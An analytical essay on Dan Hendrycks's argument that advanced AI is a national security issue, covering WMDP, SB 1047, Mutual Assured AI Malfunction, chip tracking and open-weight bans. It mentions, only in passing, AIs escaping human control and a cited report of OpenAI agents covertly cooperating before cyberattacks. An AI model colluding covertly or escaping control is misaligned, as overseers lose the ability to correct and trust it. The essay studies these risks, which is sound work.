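# Dan Hendrycks on AI as a National Security Issue

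## Why Hendrycks treats AI as a national security matter

Dan Hendrycks is a computer scientist who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit he founded to reduce large-scale risks from AI. He holds a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley (SCAI, *Dan Hendrycks*, 2025), and advises Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. Machine-learning researchers first knew him for the GELU, a small mathematical function used in many modern neural networks, and for MMLU, long a standard test for language models. Since 2024 he has argued that governments should treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, much as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The fullest version of his case is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data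 to AI developers.

### From extinction risk to national security

Hendrycks initially emphasized the global risk from AI rather than national security. On 30 May 2023, CAIS released a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement named no country or enemy, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

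In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted the dangers into malicious use, races between companies or states, accidents inside organisations, and AIs that escape human control. The paper already contains much of the later security case. It compares AI's destructive potential with that of nuclear weapons and mentions export controls as one way to restrict access to computing power. But they argued that an arms race endangers everyone in it, and that military superiority does not bring safety because rivals catch up and all sides end up more exposed. They called cooperation "paramount". They also quoted Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who had warned that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". His warning is in some tension with the deterrence plan Hendrycks proposed two years later.

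Weapons became central to Hendrycks's work in March 2024, when *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Hendrycks and Wang were both among the senior authors, a year before their strategy paper. The stated motive was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which had told officials to examine how AI could help people make chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which still used the benchmark, lists roughly 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

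To write the questions, experts first worked out how an attacker might proceed, then asked about knowledge that precedes, neighbours or forms part of what the attacker would need, so that they could publish the set without giving instructions for an attack. The benchmark also served as a test of "unlearning", which means erasing a topic from a trained model. TIME reported that, in the first version, unlearning cut one model's score on the biology questions from 76 to 31 per cent, where guessing yields 25, while its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 73 to 69. The model also did worse on virology and computer security in general, so it lost some legitimate knowledge too.

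WMDP was weak evidence that AI was already a weapons problem. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning to assemble the facts into a working plan. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on the biology questions, but TIME noted that research at the time suggested it helped a would-be bioterrorist no more than the internet did. Unlearning fails once a developer releases a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), because anyone who has them can retrain the model on the removed material. Fortune (2025) described researchers who filter the training data instead, since fixes made after training are easier to undo.

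In the summer of 2024, Hendrycks was still making a domestic case for regulation. CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test for hazards, ensure they could shut a model down, and protect whistleblowers. In *California's Draft AI Law Would Protect More Than Just People* (August 2024), Hendrycks named cyberattacks on infrastructure and engineered viruses as harms to prevent, but his main argument was about public safety and the industry's own future, and he did not mention China. He wrote that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 had halted the growth of nuclear power for decades, and that an AI disaster could do the same to AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

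Hendrycks's shift is clear in an interview later that year, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*. He now said that cooperation between the United States and China was not very tractable without a catastrophe or a convincing near miss, and that coordination would more likely mean a Western alliance. He backed export controls on AI chips with some misgivings, and favoured subsidies for American chip plants in case China invaded Taiwan. He also complained that nobody had worked out what a "low regret" platform for national competitiveness would look like. His example of a high-regret one was the military seizing the AI projects and moving them to the desert. Hendrycks was therefore using the language of great-power rivalry by late 2024, and in December the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) promised to work with the incoming administration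 to "help secure the US from AI risks".

*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared on 5 March 2025. The next day, Hendrycks and Schmidt presented its argument to general readers in a TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. They opened the article with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and called AI perhaps the most geopolitically precarious technology since the atomic bomb.

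Kevin Frazier asked Hendrycks "why now?" two weeks later on a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). Hendrycks gave two reasons. First, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, were improving so fast at software and science that AI might become a pressing political subject within months, and he wanted a strategy "lying around" when it did. Second, the American lead over China had shrunk, which undercut the plan of simply racing ahead. Both reasons reflect a change in his view of the politics and speed of AI development, not a new finding about how dangerous AI is. He told Frazier that he now put the chance of catastrophe at about 50-50, down from some 80 per cent a few years before.

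Others have since adopted the language of national security. OpenAI and Anthropic both have heads of national security policy, who appeared together in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*.

### The argument for the framing

Hendrycks's first premise is that AI is dual-use, meaning the same system can be used for both civilian purposes and weapons. He told Frazier that a model with expert-level virology skills is potentially catastrophic by definition, and that states have dealt with such technologies before. They tried to keep the medical and energy benefits of nuclear and biological technology while restricting the inputs to weapons.

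The argument depends mainly on a second premise, that AI could do enough harm to threaten a state's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues point to three sources of danger: rival states, rogue actors and AI that nobody controls. Being dual-use does not alone make AI a security matter, since fertiliser is dual-use too and ordinary regulators mostly cope with it.

The fear about rival states is that one could use superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to gain a strategic monopoly. It would then have complete dominance over every other state, including nuclear powers. Since the Cold War the great powers have lived under mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side attacks because the victim could still destroy the attacker. MAD works only while enough weapons would survive a first strike, so states hide missiles in submarines and on mobile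 launchers. Hendrycks suggested to Frazier that AI might make the submarines detectable, or produce a missile defence good enough to weaken retaliation. He said that anyone relaxed about this has to bet that no destabilising breakthroughs are left to find.

This puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, which is questionable when nobody has shown that either breakthrough is feasible. But the argument does not require them to be feasible, because a government may act merely out of fear of losing its deterrent.

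Rogue actors, by which he means terrorists and small pariah states, could not build such a system but might get hold of a less capable one. In the 2023 Overview, Hendrycks and his co-authors cited an estimate that 30,000 people had the skill and access to create new pathogens, and argued that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. Great powers have little use for such pathogens, which spread back to the country that released them. He therefore expects Washington and Beijing to share an interest in keeping the ability to make them scarce, even while they compete in other areas.

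Uncontrolled AI is an international problem because the damage would cross borders. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can then undermine its rivals, or loses control and endangers everyone. Rivals have a reason to interfere in both cases, and Hendrycks bases his proposal for deterrence by sabotage on this.

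The danger would come quickly because of what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. On paper, that equals the labour of a million researchers. They do not assume that progress would be a million times faster, but even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, and a state that started a few months ahead might finish with a lead no rival could close. The 2023 Overview also describes 10,000 copies, but with a larger gain of many decades of progress in a few months.

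Hendrycks's earlier views give some reason to doubt even the tenfold figure. In the 2024 interview he said that computing power and data drive AI progress far more than researchers' ideas do, and cited a correlation of about 95 per cent between the computing power behind various open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and their test scores. If that is right, a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on. The drop from a millionfold to tenfold allows for large bottlenecks of this kind, and the speed of the reasoning models seems to have changed his view since. Still, the example shows what would follow from a tenfold speed-up without giving evidence that one would happen.

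Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states racing towards superintelligence might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of disaster. For comparison, they recall Arthur Compton, a physicist who helped lead the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Compton is supposed to have said that work should stop if the chance of the first explosion igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. A ten per cent risk would be more than thirty thousand times that limit, though Hendrycks and colleagues give no source for Compton's number.

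The Overview had already explained how sane leaders could accept such a risk. A government that sees a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if it holds back may prefer a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but estimates of the risk of losing control of an AI are expert judgements, and they differ widely. Comparing the two therefore gives some idea of how much risk people will accept, but very little idea of how large the AI risk is.

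### The strategies he rejects

Hendrycks and colleagues compare their plan with three alternatives. The hands-off strategy would put no restrictions on AI developers, AI chip sales or the release of model weights. They object that this gives dangerous capabilities to anyone who wants them, including adversaries. Hendrycks also thinks worries about harm to innovation are mostly unfounded for chatbots. He told Frazier that testing a model for malicious uses before release takes about a week, though he allowed that AI agents might involve a real trade-off.

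Opponents of SB 1047 argued for a hands-off approach in 2024; TIME's *The Problem With California’s AI Bill* (2024) called enactment "a grave mistake". Their best argument is that restrictions impose immediate burdens and concentrate AI in a few companies and governments, while the evidence of catastrophic misuse was thin when Hendrycks first raised the issue. Hendrycks accepts part of this argument. CAIS's own review of 2024 says that open-weight models can help limit the concentration of power, and in the interview that year he described himself as "generally pro open source right now". He drew the line at publicly releasing a model with expert-level virology skills that could walk anyone through building a bioweapon. The two sides therefore disagree less about principle than about when models cross that line and whether anyone has the authority to check.

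Under a voluntary moratorium, the major powers would stop developing AI, either immediately or when tests found a hazardous capability. Hendrycks and colleagues object that militaries want exactly those capabilities, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Supporters of a halt are more pessimistic about the technology itself: Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI anytime soon with anything like current methods "would be a death sentence". If governments came to believe that, they would see no value in winning the race, and it would be in their own interest to stop.

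They could add that Hendrycks has refuted only a *voluntary* halt. He has called for research on security mechanisms in chips that would let states verify an international agreement, and he praised the Open Skies Treaty to Frazier for calming rivals through mutual inspection. A moratorium with inspectors and penalties is close to what he wants for the intelligence recursion. The remaining difference is mostly over enforcement, where he trusts threats more than signed agreements.

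The third alternative came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its annual report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations, and the first, as MeriTalk reported, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hendrycks treats this as an attempt to build superintelligence, which is fair because the commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

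Hendrycks told Frazier that nobody could hide a trillion-dollar data centre from satellites, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Many of those researchers are Chinese nationals, so a project that required security clearances would lose much of its workforce. His main objection is that China would try to stop the project rather than wait for an American monopoly or an American accident, so an effort to make the United States safe would start a confrontation.

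Defenders of the project can reasonably answer that if China is racing anyway, American restraint would only help it win. The commission's proposal met a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China, as Axios (2025) noted when it interviewed two of the commissioners. A government project could also guard its secrets better than private companies that Hendrycks himself calls "basically an open book" to Chinese spies. The original Manhattan Project supports the defenders' case too. The Soviet Union knew of it through its agents but copied the work instead of attacking it, and by Hendrycks and Schmidt's own account caught up in roughly four years. Hendrycks can reply that the two countries were wartime allies and that the bomb was never likely to give its owner a lasting monopoly, whereas a recursion might. His objection to the project therefore depends on the prediction that a rival who saw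 superintelligence coming would move to stop it.

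## Deterring superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a deterrence plan on that prediction. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as they call it, any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A "maiming attack" can range from covert interference with a model's training to a missile strike on a data centre.

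The plan includes a forecast that the standoff will arise by itself, because states can spy on and damage each other's AI projects and have strong reasons to do so. It also includes a recommendation that governments accept the standoff and make it more stable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complained that the paper blurs the forecast and the recommendation. Their *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* addresses only the forecast.

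Hendrycks and his co-authors wavered on whether MAIM already exists. Their paper claims that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but the TIME article a day later said only that "we expect it will become the default regime". The later wording is easier to defend. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why states do not already use threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress. The RAND analyst Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in these terms so far. The means of sabotage exist, but there is little sign yet that any great power is afraid enough to use them.

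### The ladder and the rules

A state worried about a rival's project would begin with espionage. It could then move to covert sabotage, then to overt cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. At each step of this escalation ladder, the rival can judge how serious the attacker is and back down before the next one. The attacker also finds out whether mild measures are enough.

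Such a standoff could easily go wrong, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose rules for it. Governments would tell each other roughly what they could not tolerate and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They would put large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people. They would also agree to inspections, which would help a rival distinguish a data centre that runs a chatbot from one used to build superintelligence.

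The oddest rule is that states should not harden their AI projects against each other. AI companies should keep out criminals and terrorists, but a data centre that could withstand a superpower would look like preparation for a bid for dominance and might provoke an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set a Cold War precedent in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences, which kept both vulnerable.

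### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAD depends on retaliation, and Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make it work. A nuclear launch crosses an unmistakable red line, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive and would probably reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that AI sabotage fails four of these conditions (the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and that the other three are doubtful.

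Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM is preventive. A state disrupts a project because it sees an imminent threat, even if no one has attacked that state. They add that the victim need not know who was responsible, since the risk of sabotage alone makes a project less attractive. They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

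The reply deals with retaliation but only partly with attribution. Hendrycks and Khoja also write that early, mild attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line, but a government that can't tell who attacked it won't know whom to negotiate with. Several of the other conditions matter as much for prevention as for retaliation, because a state still has to see the project, recognise the danger and do enough damage. The comparison with Iran is also weak, because Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

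Mazarr argues that MAD was fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement with better verification. They do not claim that it would last as long as MAD has.

### Would a rival fear domination?

The case for MAIM begins with the premise that a state would expect to lose its security, and perhaps its government, if a rival reached superintelligence alone. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any lead would be large enough to pose that threat. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind. It could probably steal an American model, and it could protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep a deterrent.

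Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could make even a small lead decisive. They say that most leading AI companies are planning for such a recursion, and that a government cannot stake its survival on the companies being wrong.

That answer works only if a recursion happens at the right speed. If it took many years, a rival could copy the results and would have little reason to risk war. If it took days, the rival would have no time to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections fall between months and years, which is the range their plan needs, but nobody has yet seen a recursion happen.

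Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different rates in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would still have to make things, so no one would gain complete dominance in a single moment. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Still, he accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, because Chinese leaders who believed the US had made a sudden breakthrough might act on that belief even if it were false.

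### Would it know when to act?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose the recursion as a red line. Abecassis objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react. A state might go from acceptable automated programming to a decisive cyberweapon before its rivals understood what was happening. It could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. A model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, and developers can improve it further after training. MIRI therefore favours earlier limits, on chip manufacturing or on the concentration of computing power.

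Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion lasting months would leave time to respond, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if there were too little time. They also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

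The example shows that uncertainty about the *response* can deter. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas an outsider might not know whether a recursion had begun.

A recent figure shows how hard this could be. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated its own model was leading about a quarter of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate covers work under human supervision and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

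This is not a recursion by Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, which requires fully autonomous research, "distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D". But a Chinese analyst could not tell from that definition what to recommend at 60 per cent, or at 95 per cent if the remaining humans approve nearly everything the AI proposes. Anthropic could move from assisted to autonomous research without crossing the line on any particular day.

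The figure does help Hendrycks's case in one way, by showing that companies can try to measure automation and publish the results. Governments could attach warnings to particular levels of automation, but they would first need a better measure, because a rival has little reason to trust a percentage that depends on the company's own models.

Jason Ross Arnold argues more broadly that a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. His article, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Foreign intelligence services can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from new algorithms and more efficient training, which is why DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials. Development may also be spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough may come faster than spies can report it. Spying to monitor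 a project is also hard to distinguish from spying to copy it.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress would be dangerous. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and wrongly concluding that China is about to win the race. An attack would then start a conflict over a threat that didn't exist. If the United States instead missed a real breakthrough, China could gain the dominance that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

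Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility is a problem with AI races in general and that MAIM would reduce it through communication and inspection. Abecassis calls the argument for inspection circular, because a state would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but would need inspections to know when sabotage was justified.

Espionage can partly solve this circular problem. Hendrycks and Khoja say security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, so a state could start with stolen information and demand inspections later. But Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. If so, China would have good evidence on which to base its threats, while the United States would often have to guess.

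### Would it attack?

A government that recognised the danger might still decide not to act. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that did enough damage. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Missile strikes on American soil would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

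In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) worry about the opposite error, that a state will attack too early based on poor intelligence. They warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and describe threats of sabotage as unilateral and coercive.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage in response is self-defence. This is reasonable when the bid is real and imminent. It does not help much when neither side can tell whether it is, since a state that attacked a harmless project would also claim self-defence.

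Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that early or mistaken attacks are a risk of any race to superintelligence. That is true if, as they forecast, states would resort to sabotage anyway. But if states would otherwise leave each other's data centres alone, a doctrine that makes such attacks more acceptable adds to the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja say that norms *should* become more accepting of efforts to disrupt superintelligence projects, so they cannot attribute all of MAIM's risk to the race itself.

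### Would the attack work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think advanced AI development is easy to disrupt. It depends on fragile supply chains and needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware. The data centres that hold this hardware are so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground.

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel provided a partial test. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that two of the three clusters in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Amazon's Bahrain service was disrupted again later that month after more drone attacks, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

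The strikes support the claim that data centres are physically vulnerable. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) noted that data centres are conspicuous, rely on exposed equipment and have defences designed to stop intruders on the ground. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site for its suspected support of enemy military and intelligence work. Iran has therefore shown that it will treat commercial data centres as military targets.

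But Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, described the disruption as localised and limited, and Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. A very large training run would be harder to move because it may need huge numbers of chips working together, but a developer with several suitable sites could continue elsewhere.

Iran's strikes are also weak evidence of how great powers would treat each other. Iran was retaliating in an open war after American and Israeli strikes had killed its supreme leader, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). It was not trying to stop a superintelligence project, and the data centres it hit were in small states without nuclear weapons. Its strikes do not show whether China would dare to strike a data centre in Virginia, or how the United States would respond.

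Mazarr argues that neither power could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that only a few sites are large enough for the most advanced training, so an attacker would not need to hit hundreds. But this reply would be weaker if developers learned to spread training over many smaller sites.

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than delay AI development. Developers can restart from an earlier copy of a model and shut down machines before an attack spreads. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other covertly, and both continue at a slower pace. He had not yet seen even military strikes stop development in a game. He notes that the sample is limited and that a game's results depend heavily on its designers' assumptions.

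### Would the target back down?

Rehman and colleagues raise the most awkward problem for MAIM as a deterrent. A state loses its project whether it halts the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

A state could threaten a defiant rival with greater harm by including targets outside AI. MIRI observes that this changes the plan from deterrence by denial, where the attacker only makes the project fail, to deterrence by punishment. Punishment gives the rival a stronger reason to stop but also makes a wider war more likely.

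Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could be useful even against a state determined to continue its project. Sabotage would slow the project down, and protecting it would use up money and effort. A government might also choose safer methods if it knew that a recursion carried the greatest risk of attack. If the government ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would have better evidence of hostile intent.

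These are real benefits, but they fall short of the original claim that no power would dare to seek a monopoly. A year's delay could be very valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer or diplomats used it to reach an agreement, but it could leave everyone worse off if the project ended up underground, heavily defended and more secret.

### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, put numbers on the forecast. He took the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, and gave three probabilities:

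- 70 per cent that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence;
- 60 per cent that China, if it expects this, will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months;
- 60 per cent that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying them gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. Delaney describes this as the chance that the dynamics of MAIM slow AI development by at least six months.

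Raising each probability by ten percentage points changes the result to 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten changes it to 15 per cent. Since the inputs are one analyst's judgements, the calculation is mainly useful for showing where people disagree.

Each of Delaney's probabilities already assumes that the earlier premises hold, so multiplying them does not require the premises to be independent, though Delaney treats them as largely so. The connections between the premises matter when someone changes one of the probabilities. If the United States credibly promised severe retaliation and the chance of its backing down fell to 30 per cent, the total would fall to about 13 per cent if nothing else changed. But, as Delaney recognises, China would also be less likely to attack a country that it expected to fight back. If the probability of an attack fell from 60 to 40 per cent, the total would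 be about 8 per cent.

Another problem is that Delaney's 25 per cent is the chance that Chinese attacks cause a six-month delay and that the United States backs down. His second premise already includes the delay, so his numbers imply a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that the attacks cause one, whether or not the United States backs down. Neither figure counts the case in which the United States expects sabotage and never starts racing. Deterrence would be most successful in that case, so the estimate may understate the chance that MAIM works.

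### Vulnerable or resilient data centres

Even if the forecast is unlikely to come true, governments could try to bring the standoff about. Delaney says the case for trying depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

The RAND critics would rather make AI projects harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each disperses and protects its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Hendrycks would see some of these protections as provocative.

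Which side is right depends largely on how suddenly one state could pull ahead. If progress remains gradual, a protected data centre poses little threat to other states, and a promise not to attack it would be fairly easy to keep. If a recursion could produce an overwhelming lead within months, a rival would have good reason to fear a data centre that it could neither inspect nor disable. Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that an AI leads rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in half a year. This is some reason not to rely on a slow transition, though that share does not measure how much faster the research goes.

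## Chip controls, AI in the armed forces and his ties to the defence world

Sabotage can only deter someone who has a large AI project to lose. Terrorist groups have no such project and may not respond to threats as a great power would. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to limit what rogue actors can do. They call this nonproliferation, after the agreements that keep nuclear material out of terrorists' hands, and apply it to AI chips, the weights of trained models, and the safeguards on models the public can use.

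In an interview for the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, Hendrycks said that this part of the plan "is not about restricting access to other superpowers". He thought cutting them off would be harder and might backfire. If China had no chips at all, it might invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's best AI chips, just to take away the American advantage. He would rather have China's help, and he and his co-authors think Beijing could have selfish reasons to keep track of its AI chips, just as the United States did when it helped Russia secure loose uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed.

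### Tracking chips like uranium

Under their licensing system, sellers of high-end AI chips would tell the government which chips they were selling, who was buying them and where the chips might go next. Buyers with a good record might not need a licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and check the chips there against the declared list. Between visits, they could rely on tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use. Officials would also verify that chips declared obsolete were out of use, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

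Unlike uranium, a chip can report its own location. New firmware, the software closest to the hardware, could time how long signals take to travel between the chip and several known landmarks. No signal can travel more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds within that time must be less than 150 kilometres away. Real networks are slower and less direct, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect the estimate to be accurate only to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is enough to tell whether a chip is in the right country. A chip in the wrong one could switch itself off. Chips could also stop working without regular cryptographic permission, or be blocked from connecting to chips outside an approved list, which would make it harder to assemble a secret supercomputer.

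These measures would not stop all smuggling, and Hendrycks and his co-authors claim only that they would reduce the number of working chips that smugglers deliver. How much that would hamper terrorists depends on what they want to do. Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that he worried about a group running 100,000 hacking AIs at once against critical infrastructure. That would take a lot of chips, so chip controls should help. But a group that wanted advice on making a pathogen could download a finished model and run a single copy. The foundation's article also cites a Reuters finding that Chinese military research institutes and other buyers had obtained small batches of Nvidia chips despite American export bans. A batch that size might be enough for a terrorist group, though it would hardly matter to China's AI industry.

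The system's likely use is also in tension with its stated aim. The strategy paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and then reroutes them to China. Inspectors who caught it would be enforcing American export controls against a superpower, which gives China less reason to cooperate with the tracking system.

### Protecting models from terrorists but not superpowers

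A trained model's weights are files that a thief could copy. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to protect them against well-funded terrorist groups and against employees who might leak them out of conviction. Some measures are mundane, such as locking unattended screens and closing the blinds during internal presentations. Companies would also restrict access to the weights to staff who need it. Governments would share intelligence on hackers and change the law to allow more thorough background checks.

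They don't think companies should try to keep out the most capable states. That could take years of extreme effort, and companies would lose much of their workforce if they required security clearances, as would a government-run project. Hendrycks said on the Lawfare podcast with Frazier that a spy could break into the iPhones of a few key decision-makers. Tight secrecy would also undercut the mutual inspection he wants between rivals.

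The argument is persuasive about China but less so about North Korea. Hendrycks counts small pariah states as rogue actors, and his paper notes that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking. Security that stops a rich terrorist group may not stop a government with a professional hacking force. A superpower could also steal a model and fail to protect its copy. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply in part that public release is probably a far greater threat than theft by a superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than superpowers to make bioweapons.

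Companies also have to stop terrorists from misusing models through ordinary chatbots and apps. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal processing turns to weapons. Verified virologists could get fuller access than anonymous users. Much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified, which makes it hard for companies to test these safeguards fully themselves, so Hendrycks and colleagues want mandatory government tests. They would also have the law presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause serious harm. They propose this instead of licensing developers because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

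In the summer of 2026, the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to release it, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Some secrecy is reasonable if the tests draw on classified knowledge about weapons, but it stops outsiders from judging whether the tests are good.

### The ban on releasing expert virologists

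Such safeguards, like unlearning, fail once a developer publishes a model's weights, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the abilities of an expert virologist.

They also wrote in March 2025 that some leading models without biological safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. By test scores alone, the best closed models had therefore already reached the red line when it was proposed, and open-weight models have not been far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

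Raschka used general benchmark scores, so open models may lag further in virology, especially if their developers removed dangerous material from the training data. But the strategy paper appeared 21 months ago. If the gap in virology is similar to the general one, somebody has probably already released an open model that matches the closed models of early 2025, and no agreement can undo that. A ban could still cover more capable models, but it would need China's consent because the best open-weight model is Chinese. Governments might also have only a few months to act after a closed model first showed a dangerous ability.

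Test scores may be a poor trigger for a ban, though. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence than any quiz of what a beginner could do with those models. It suggests that laboratory work requires practical skills that a chatbot's knowledge does not easily replace.

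The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, since a small effect is hard to distinguish from chance with 153 people. It is also weak evidence about people with some training, who may lack only a few specific pieces of knowledge. And it doesn't show what late-2026 models can do, because they are more than a year newer than the ones tested. A model that is better at spotting a beginner's mistakes might help where the older ones did not.

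A government that waited for better laboratory trials would often be too late to stop a release. Hong and colleagues published their results more than half a year after the models they tested came out, and Raschka estimates that open-weight developers need only three months to catch up. A government that relied on test scores instead might ban models that would not have helped a terrorist much. The best argument for Hendrycks's ban is that a government can lift it later if a model turns out to be harmless, but nobody can reverse a release. That favours delaying a release when the evidence is unclear, but it leaves open how long to wait and which test to trust.

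### Drones, command and cyberattacks

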